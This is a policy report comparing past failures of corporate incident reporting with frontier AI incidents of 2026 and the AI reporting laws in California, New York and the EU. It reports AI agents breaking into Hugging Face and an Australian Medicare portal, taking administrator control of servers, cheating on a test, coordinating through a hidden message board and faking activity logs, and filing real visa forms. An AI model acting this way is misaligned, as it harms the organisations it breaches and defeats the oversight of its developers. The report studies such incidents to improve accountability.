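More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise filed its first report under NHTSA's crash reporting order on time but omitted the dragging. A fuller report ten days after the crash also omitted it.

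Cruise staff had also tried to show officials a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that they intended to rely on the video instead of explaining what it showed, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

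Cruise received three more penalties in 2024. It agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension hurt the company far more than these penalties did, because it stopped the business.

Regulators discovered Cruise's omission within weeks, while those at Olympus, Philips and GM lasted for years. The crash happened on a public street and was recorded on video, and several agencies were asking about it and could compare what Cruise had told them.

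### The reactor vendor's warning before Three Mile Island

A manufacturer can also fail to pass on information without trying to hide it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Cooling water was escaping, but the operators cut back the emergency supply because a gauge indicated that the system had too much water. They found the open valve in about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power, and its core was unharmed.

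In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core and damage the fuel. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions. Another department raised technical questions about his proposed wording, nobody resolved them, and the instructions never went out.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident noted that Dunn had written his memo 13 months earlier.

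Telling the vendor first had partly worked. Babcock & Wilcox had the expertise to see what the Davis-Besse incident meant for other plants, which a single plant's staff might not have had, but it didn't pass the lesson on to its other customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also looked into the incident and hadn't alerted them either, so telling the regulator first might not have prevented the accident. Later in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up an institute whose work includes sharing information about such events among operators.

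### Warnings that regulators received

In September 2013, the FDA began investigating whether duodenoscopes were spreading bacteria between patients. By then, Olympus and another maker had sent the agency five outbreak reports. Staff who searched the database found only one of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why it took years for the FDA to warn about infections* (2016). The agency took another 17 months to warn hospitals, and by that time at least 195 patients in 16 hospitals had fallen ill.

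Philips also had trouble finding reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database. According to the FDA inspectors, its staff searched MAUDE in about February 2021 for reports of foam degradation in the ventilators and found three, although at least 14 of the complaints Philips had examined in 2018 had reports. If a company misses reports about its own product, a regulator that doesn't yet suspect a problem is unlikely to find them.

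The FDA also had hundreds of other Philips complaints, some describing black powder or contamination, and ProPublica found no evidence that the agency acted on any of them before the recall. The agency says the debris could have come from outside the machines and that the reports naming foam didn't describe any harm to patients. It says staff read every complaint, but hasn't said when they read these. Around 2010, about 20 people at the agency read the reports on all devices, and some kept track of the most alarming ones on sticky notes.

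The company's withholding and the agency's neglect probably made each other worse. Thirty reports naming foam over ten years, or about three a year, would be easy to miss among millions. More than a thousand would have been harder to overlook, even with a poor search tool.

The FDA has also made delays harder to see afterwards. It tells makers that file a follow-up report to replace the date they first learned of the problem, and the public database doesn't show the original. ProPublica and the *Post-Gazette* compared old and new versions of more than 100,000 reports by two dozen large makers and found changed dates on one in five. Olympus changed the dates on duodenoscope reports more than 2,000 times. Olympus and Philips said they were following the FDA's instructions, and the agency says it keeps the earlier versions.

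NHTSA received complaints directly from car owners, a route GM didn't control. A *New York Times* analysis in March 2014 counted more than 260 complaints over 11 years about GM cars that shut off while moving. The agency also had help from two outside research centres. The House exhibit list includes their investigations of crashes in which air bags didn't inflate, one of them from July 2005.

In 2007, the head of the NHTSA division that screens for defects proposed investigating air bag failures in these cars. He cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from the manufacturer. A panel decided there was no clear trend, and the agency again declined to investigate in 2010. The agency, like GM, did not connect the stalls with the air bag failures. A state trooper did, as Senator Amy Klobuchar noted at the hearing. In July 2013, a senior NHTSA official told GM in an email that it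 was "slow to communicate, slow to act", according to Gulf Times. The agency still hadn't opened an investigation of the switch when GM announced the recall.

The Madoff fraud is a clear case of a regulator failing to use a direct report. Bernard Madoff claimed to earn steady profits by trading shares and options, but was paying old clients with new clients' money. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm, worked out that the profits were impossible. He took his analysis to the Boston office of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, in 2000 and again in 2001. In November 2005 he sent its New York office a memo titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, which listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC opened an investigation and closed it without finding the fraud. Madoff confessed to his sons in December 2008, and they reported him.

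The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. Staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations, and they never properly checked his trades with an independent party. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that should have held his clients' shares. He expected them to catch him, but the investigators didn't follow it up.

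Markopolos's memo was early, detailed and expert, and it reached the SEC without passing through Madoff's firm, which is almost everything reformers hope for from a direct route. But the SEC then asked Madoff for the facts, so he could still shape what investigators learned. Some staff also distrusted Markopolos because he was neither an employee nor an investor and might have wanted a reward. A regulator that opens a direct channel therefore needs people who can check a report without relying on the company it concerns.

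### What case files can establish

Inquiries can show what people at a company knew and how they reasoned, which a count of reports cannot. The Olympus plea establishes that a named official knew of a duty and took part in breaching it. A GM engineer's finding came a month before the company's reply about the Erickson crash, so honest ignorance by the company as a whole is unlikely to explain the reply. The Philips notes record the faulty medical reasoning behind one decision.

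Investigators depend heavily on who talks to them. GM and Cruise each paid for the investigation that supplies much of what outsiders know about its case. Several of ProPublica's sources were former Philips employees who wouldn't give their names. The facts a company admits in a guilty plea are more reliable, but the company negotiates which facts to admit.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer, too. An inspector who knows that foam was the problem can search for "foam". In 2012, a reviewer at Philips or the FDA would have had to pick foam out from everything else that can go wrong with a breathing machine. Owners' complaints about GM cars were hard to interpret for a similar reason, since cars stall for many reasons, most of them unrelated to air bags.

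These cases cannot show how often companies withhold information, because they were investigated only after something failed. Suppose 1,000 products develop a serious hazard, and the makers of 50 conceal it. Concealment gives the hazard time to do damage, so 20 of those 50 end in disaster, compared with 10 of the other 950. Investigators who study all 30 disasters will find concealment in 20 of them, or 67%, when the true rate is 5%. They will not see the 30 products whose makers concealed a hazard that never led to disaster.

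The same selection affects the cases used to criticize regulators. If the SEC had caught Madoff in 2001, few people would remember Markopolos's tip, and nobody keeps a list of the crashes that agencies prevented by reading the reports they received. To estimate how often companies hold back reports, a regulator would have to inspect complaint files at companies chosen at random, including those that have never had a scandal.

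## Frontier AI incidents of 2026: who learned what, and when

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep transcripts of what their models do in training and tests. These transcripts are their closest equivalent to a device maker's complaint files. When OpenAI and Anthropic searched theirs in 2026, they found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into or misused other organisations' systems weeks or months earlier. In most known cases, the developer found the incident first and decided whom to tell. The best documented exception is a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and disclosed it publicly before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

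### A victim that reported first

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company's own monitoring detected them. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement.

The company didn't know which model was behind the attack. It suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In fact, the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off.

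Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the timeline within hours, so it could describe the damage well. But only OpenAI's transcripts could show whose agents these were and what they had been asked to do. In the pump case, the information is similarly split between the ward and the maker. Unlike the ward, Hugging Face knew at once that something had gone wrong and could report it without the developer's help.

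OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July, and at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

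It took nine days from the first intrusion to identify the developer. The last step was quick because both companies held a few identical details. A regulator comparing two reports could use a shared incident number in the same way.

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) mentioned briefing its own Safety and Security Committee, working with Hugging Face and reporting a flaw to a software vendor, but it named no government agency among those it had told. It may have told some agencies privately, and whether any law required it to is a separate question.

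### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a cybersecurity test, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server. The responders closed some of the gaps, and testing resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July.

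The leaders handling the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. Hindsight makes such signals look clearer, as it did with Philips's foam, but the message board was one of the most important signals here, and it apparently never reached the people who could have judged it.

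OpenAI quickly reported a flaw in the server software to the software's maker, on 6 July, the day after responders found the damage. Security staff have an established route for reporting a flaw, but there seems to have been no equivalent for reporting that agents were behaving strangely. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

A regulator that relies on the developer to report therefore also depends on how news moves within the company. Under the FDA's rules, a device maker's reporting period starts when any employee learns of a reportable event. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's period would have started about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if what the team saw in late May had been reportable. A rule that started the period only when senior staff understood the problem would have started it after the attack.

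### How the account changed between July and August

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day as an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The table compares these with the two July announcements.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
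| Whose agents | Unknown | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | OpenAI's |
| Scale | More than 17,000 recorded events | No figure | Code run on 41 production servers | About 700 agents in the attack |
| Messages between agents | Not described | Not mentioned | A message board, first seen in May | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Purpose | Unknown | To obtain test solutions | To cheat on the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
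| Earlier warnings at OpenAI | Unknown | Not mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's response was out of scope |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. A reader of the July announcement could easily have pictured only one or two models going too far. Coordination on that scale is a different kind of hazard, because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were sharing discoveries and dividing up work.

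OpenAI labelled its July findings preliminary, and its understanding was still changing while the reviewers were there. The team that wrote the announcement may not have known what another team had seen in May. The omissions therefore aren't good evidence of concealment, but they do show how little a regulator could have learned from a first report written two days after the alert, and why the regulator would need a follow-up.

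One sentence in the July announcement is harder to attribute to haste. After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the team's alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack three days before the alert. A reader of the July announcement could think OpenAI had spotted the attack by itself, although the wording can be read as accurate and OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own side.

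Hugging Face also supplied detail sooner. By late July it had published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its own announcement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full account 36 days after its first one, disclosing, among other things, that agents in unrelated work had used exposed Hugging Face account tokens in May.

### The terms of the outside review

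Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

OpenAI set the period in scope to start on 26 June, because a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, and to end on 13 July, because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Everything known about the missed warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

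The investigators of the TWA Flight 514 crash had no such limit and looked back seven years. If the FAA had been able to restrict them to the final weeks before the crash, they might have blamed the crew and missed the agency's own role.

The agreement listed seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had also argued that a proper investigation should look for root causes in a model's training. That was out of scope, so the main account of the training is OpenAI's own analysis.

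OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review, apart from a broad description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The reviewers also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

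METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledged that these concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting the report, though it stands by its findings. Tirole's worry about long relationships between inspectors and the people they inspect applies here. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

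It needed that access because three people could not read all the material, which comprised about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The reviewers had AI agents do much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. That model accounted for about 5% of the attack activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team. METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and had probably made errors that nobody caught.

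Despite these limits, the review added a lot. OpenAI provided unredacted transcripts and let the reviewers question nine of its researchers. METR estimated that the data captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The figure of 700 agents is more credible because it came from people outside the company. But the review can't show how well OpenAI handled the incident, because the agreement didn't let the reviewers examine that. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't have corrected it.

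### The Medicare portal

When the two reports came out on 26 August, OpenAI had known for at least two weeks about another break-in, at an Australian government website. Australia did not learn of it for another two weeks. METR had no reason to ask about other break-ins, because the terms of its review excluded the question of whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern.

The website was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The government later said no personal information was involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an unusually precise account of what followed, based on documents released to the Australian parliament in November.

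| Stage | Dates | Days | Who held the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia |

The first stage took 54 of the 92 days, or 59%. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back over billions of training and test runs, and Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal, hadn't noticed it. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened this stage. It would have been shorter only if OpenAI had monitored the agent at the time or Services Australia had detected the intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did.

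The date dividing the first two stages is also uncertain. The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it may have known earlier. If so, the first stage was shorter and OpenAI held the information for more than 29 days.

Those 29 days are the clearest reporting failure. OpenAI may have spent some of them checking what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The EU's rule on exploited software flaws works that way, requiring a first notice within 24 hours.

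OpenAI then sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems. It arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning in Canberra. Nobody read it until a routine check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. On Monday, staff started testing whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday. Another four days passed before the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

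The email's wording may have contributed to the slow response. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified, and offered to brief the agency's security team. Researchers write to vendors this way under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the inbox was a sensible place for such a message. But OpenAI also disclosed in the email that its own agent had used the flaw to read files on a government server, and added that it had found no sign of access to patient records. Staff sorting through tip-offs could still have mistaken the first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system for one more report of a flaw to check.

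Ministers didn't feel they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Albanese objected to the delay and to the way OpenAI had notified the government. It also reports that an inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

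The harm in this case was small. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as not particularly sensitive, and the government has since published it. The same delays could have mattered far more if the agent had reached patient records. A named contact and a phone call might have saved most of the last nine days, with almost no effort from either side.

### Incidents that developers found in their own records

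The Hugging Face disclosure led to a series of searches. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's admission on 21 July led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and got into real organisations' systems, and it published them on 30 July. Anthropic might not have looked when it did if Hugging Face had not disclosed its breach.

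That search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, when it came across a further set of runs with internet access while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents. It says it has notified everyone affected.

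An outside reviewer can therefore help before reading anything, because the company has to gather its records and may notice what it overlooked. But what a developer finds also depends on what it is looking for. In late September, after the larger scan, Anthropic discovered that a model had been filing visa applications on the State Department's live website. The scan may not have included those runs, or its designers may have been looking for break-ins, and filling in a public form is not a break-in.

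The model was supposed to complete a practice version of the form. It submitted one real application in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next evening that gave no details of the government agencies involved. The number of applications became public because a State Department official gave it to journalists.

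Anthropic's report also covered a false tip about a homicide that an agent sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that Anthropic found these incidents through an audit it began in July. The 19 visa applications in August were therefore filed while the company was already searching for earlier incidents.

The State Department and the police had the evidence from the start, but an incomplete application looks abandoned and a false tip looks like a hoax. Neither could have reported an AI incident, because neither had any sign that an AI was involved. A direct reporting route for victims would have helped only if the agent had identified itself.

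In response, the White House insisted that all AI companies disclose such incidents immediately, but it didn't specify a penalty for failing to. OpenAI had already announced a framework for tracking and disclosing unauthorised actions by its models. In September it disclosed that agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Outsiders therefore learned of most cases at least two months after they happened, and from OpenAI's own account.

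Some accounts came from organisations other than the developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and Trajectory Labs each published an account of an incident that involved them both. Readers can compare those two reports, which isn't possible for most of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own files.

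### What the known cases leave out

| Incident | Who detected it | Who heard first | Delay | Who wrote the first account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Law enforcement and the public, by 16 July | Three to five days, and nine until OpenAI identified its agents | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | Services Australia | 83 days to the email, 92 to the prime minister's office | OpenAI |
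| Visa forms, May and August | Anthropic | State Department | Four to five months for the first form, 38 to 68 days for the rest | Anthropic |
| False homicide tip, 18 July | Anthropic | Unclear | 83 days to the public report | Anthropic |
| Test incident, January | Anthropic | Unclear | About seven months to discovery | Anthropic |

The Hugging Face attack, the only case that the victim detected, had by far the shortest delay. That is weak evidence for direct reporting, because the attack was also the largest and most conspicuous. A victim has much less to notice when an agent reads a few files or submits a form.

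The table can include only disclosed incidents, so it omits any that the victim missed and the developer either never looked for or found and kept to itself. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in it partly because they searched their transcripts and published what they found, much as Becton Dickinson seemed late in its reporting after it reviewed its old service records. A developer with no published incidents may have had none, or may not have checked.

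Some incidents may leave no transcript for a developer to search. Hugging Face reasonably but wrongly suspected that its attacker might be using an open-weight model. Whoever runs such a model on their own computers also controls the logs. If an agent using such a model had entered the Medicare portal in June, Services Australia would have received no email in September, and it had not noticed anything itself.

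## Frontier AI reporting laws tested against the 2026 incidents

In most of the known 2026 incidents, the developer chose whom to tell and when. Laws in California and the European Union already limited that choice, at least on paper, and New York's will do so from January 2027. The first serious test of these laws came when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to. California officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack to the state.

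| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
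| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The provider first, then others including the authorities | Immediately | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What a Californian report contains

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents involving models above that threshold. Reporting is voluntary for models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

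Under the reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could fit all this into one paragraph. OpenAI could have left out the message board its staff saw in May, the alert in June and the number of agents.

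Under the reporting section of California's law, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, so it could withhold later findings without breaking that section. Medical device makers must send such updates, and Olympus pleaded guilty after failing to do so.

The 24-hour rule changes who receives a report as well as when it is due. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

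Members of the public can also report through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. However, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A victim would also struggle to explain why an incident qualifies. Hugging Face, for example, knew that someone had broken into its servers but couldn't have known whether a model had deceived its developer.

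Staff have some protection if they report serious dangers to the authorities. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from that protection and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Why the Hugging Face attack may not qualify

California, New York and Illinois (in a law called SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition has four categories:

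- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

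A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the fourth category could apply.

That category sets three conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the first by deceiving OpenAI, but in July there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The second was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. The third looked hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than mass injury.

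KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* went further, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more convincing, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports 16 days later. Mission Local says agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that there was deception than it was in July.

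The third condition is still debatable. The text of the law on ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) page includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of the routes to catastrophe. Hundreds of agents did that and then attacked another company. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the incident, though it did little damage, demonstrated a greater risk of a much worse attack. Snow's conclusion was defensible on the July evidence but looks weaker after the August reports.

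The definition was broader until late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly analysis. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have required reports of models acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could also have disputed whether the attack met that condition.

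### How the threshold decides who hears

A reporting threshold affects where a report goes as well as what counts as an incident, because under all three state laws the developer applies the threshold first. If the developer decides that an incident falls short, the report stays in its own files. The pump maker has the same power when it decides that sepsis, not its pump, injured the patient.

The Californian test is also harder to apply because it combines three uncertain judgements. If a developer's lawyers think an incident has a 60% chance of meeting each condition, and those chances are independent, it has only about a 22% chance of meeting all three. The lawyers could then honestly advise against reporting it. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk has grown, until they have the details a report would provide.

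The form also discourages developers from reporting incidents that may not qualify. A developer must explain why the incident qualifies, so it would have to state in writing that its model had deceived it and had demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Few companies would volunteer that statement when a plausible reading of the law let them stay silent. With a simpler form, developers could describe what happened and leave the classification to the state.

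A device maker that decides not to report must keep its reasoning on file for FDA inspectors, but California's reporting section has no such requirement. Officials could form a view on the Hugging Face attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made it public. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation, which may reveal more than a report would have, but he too knew about the attack because it was public.

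The lack of a report is therefore hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Developers may have had no qualifying incidents, or they may have had some but decided they didn't qualify.

### What the deadlines would have changed

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's. But when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that takes three weeks to make that determination could therefore still report on time.

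Neither New York's nor California's deadline would have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face attack sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. If the attack had qualified for reporting, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's rule and by 4 August under California's.

The Medicare breach almost certainly fell below the reporting threshold, because it injured nobody and there is no public sign of deception. Had it qualified, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, since OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. That is two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to California, which may pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government. The law has no provision for telling the foreign agency whose website an agent broke into.

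*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agent sent a false homicide tip in July, and that Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline counted from detection because it detected the tip only in late September and told Philadelphia police in early October.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

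- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, adds deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

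The Code's commitments also go much further than SB 53's requirements. The first report can be brief, but later ones should cover the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguard failures and related patterns such as near misses. A full report on the Hugging Face attack would therefore have needed to cover the earlier warnings inside OpenAI. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and to make it easier for users and other third parties to report them.

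Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the AI Office, but this isn't clear evidence that the law worked. OpenAI was also telling the public, and a spokesperson said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. The threat of a penalty was also weak in July, because the Commission couldn't fine providers under these rules until August 2026.

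The Act is likely weak on unreleased models, because it mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part in the attack, alongside a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had a better argument that it had no duty to report the attack to the AI Office.

Staff and outsiders can also report to the AI Office without going through the provider. The office opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025, and companies that build products on someone else's model can submit complaints to the office. But anyone reporting would first have to know that an incident had happened, and a developer's staff can see an attack that begins in its own tests more easily than outsiders can.

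### Article 26(5): the provider first, then the authorities

The Act's other reporting rules cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking. The deployer, the organisation using the system, is often the most likely to see the harm.

In an invented case, an employer finds on 6 March 2028 that its hiring software has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. This is a serious incident because it breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 26(5), the employer must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the relevant national authority. Under Article 73, the provider must also report to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident or, where applicable, of the deployer (here, the employer) becoming aware of it. On the stricter reading, the 15 days run from the employer's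 discovery, so the provider's report is due by 21 March even if the employer informed it late. If the employer can't reach the provider, the duties in Article 73 pass to the employer.

This is a form of parallel reporting, although the provider is told first. Unlike an American hospital reporting a serious injury, the European employer sends the authority its own report whatever the provider decides, and the authority can compare the two reports. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also forbids it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

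The order could still influence the employer's account. Article 26(5) sets no maximum gap between telling the provider and telling the authority. An employer that waits for the provider's explanation may repeat it instead of giving its own, especially if it depends on the provider for technical support. The rule sets no order for reporting risks before any harm occurs. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system.

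Article 26(5) does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect before those dates either.

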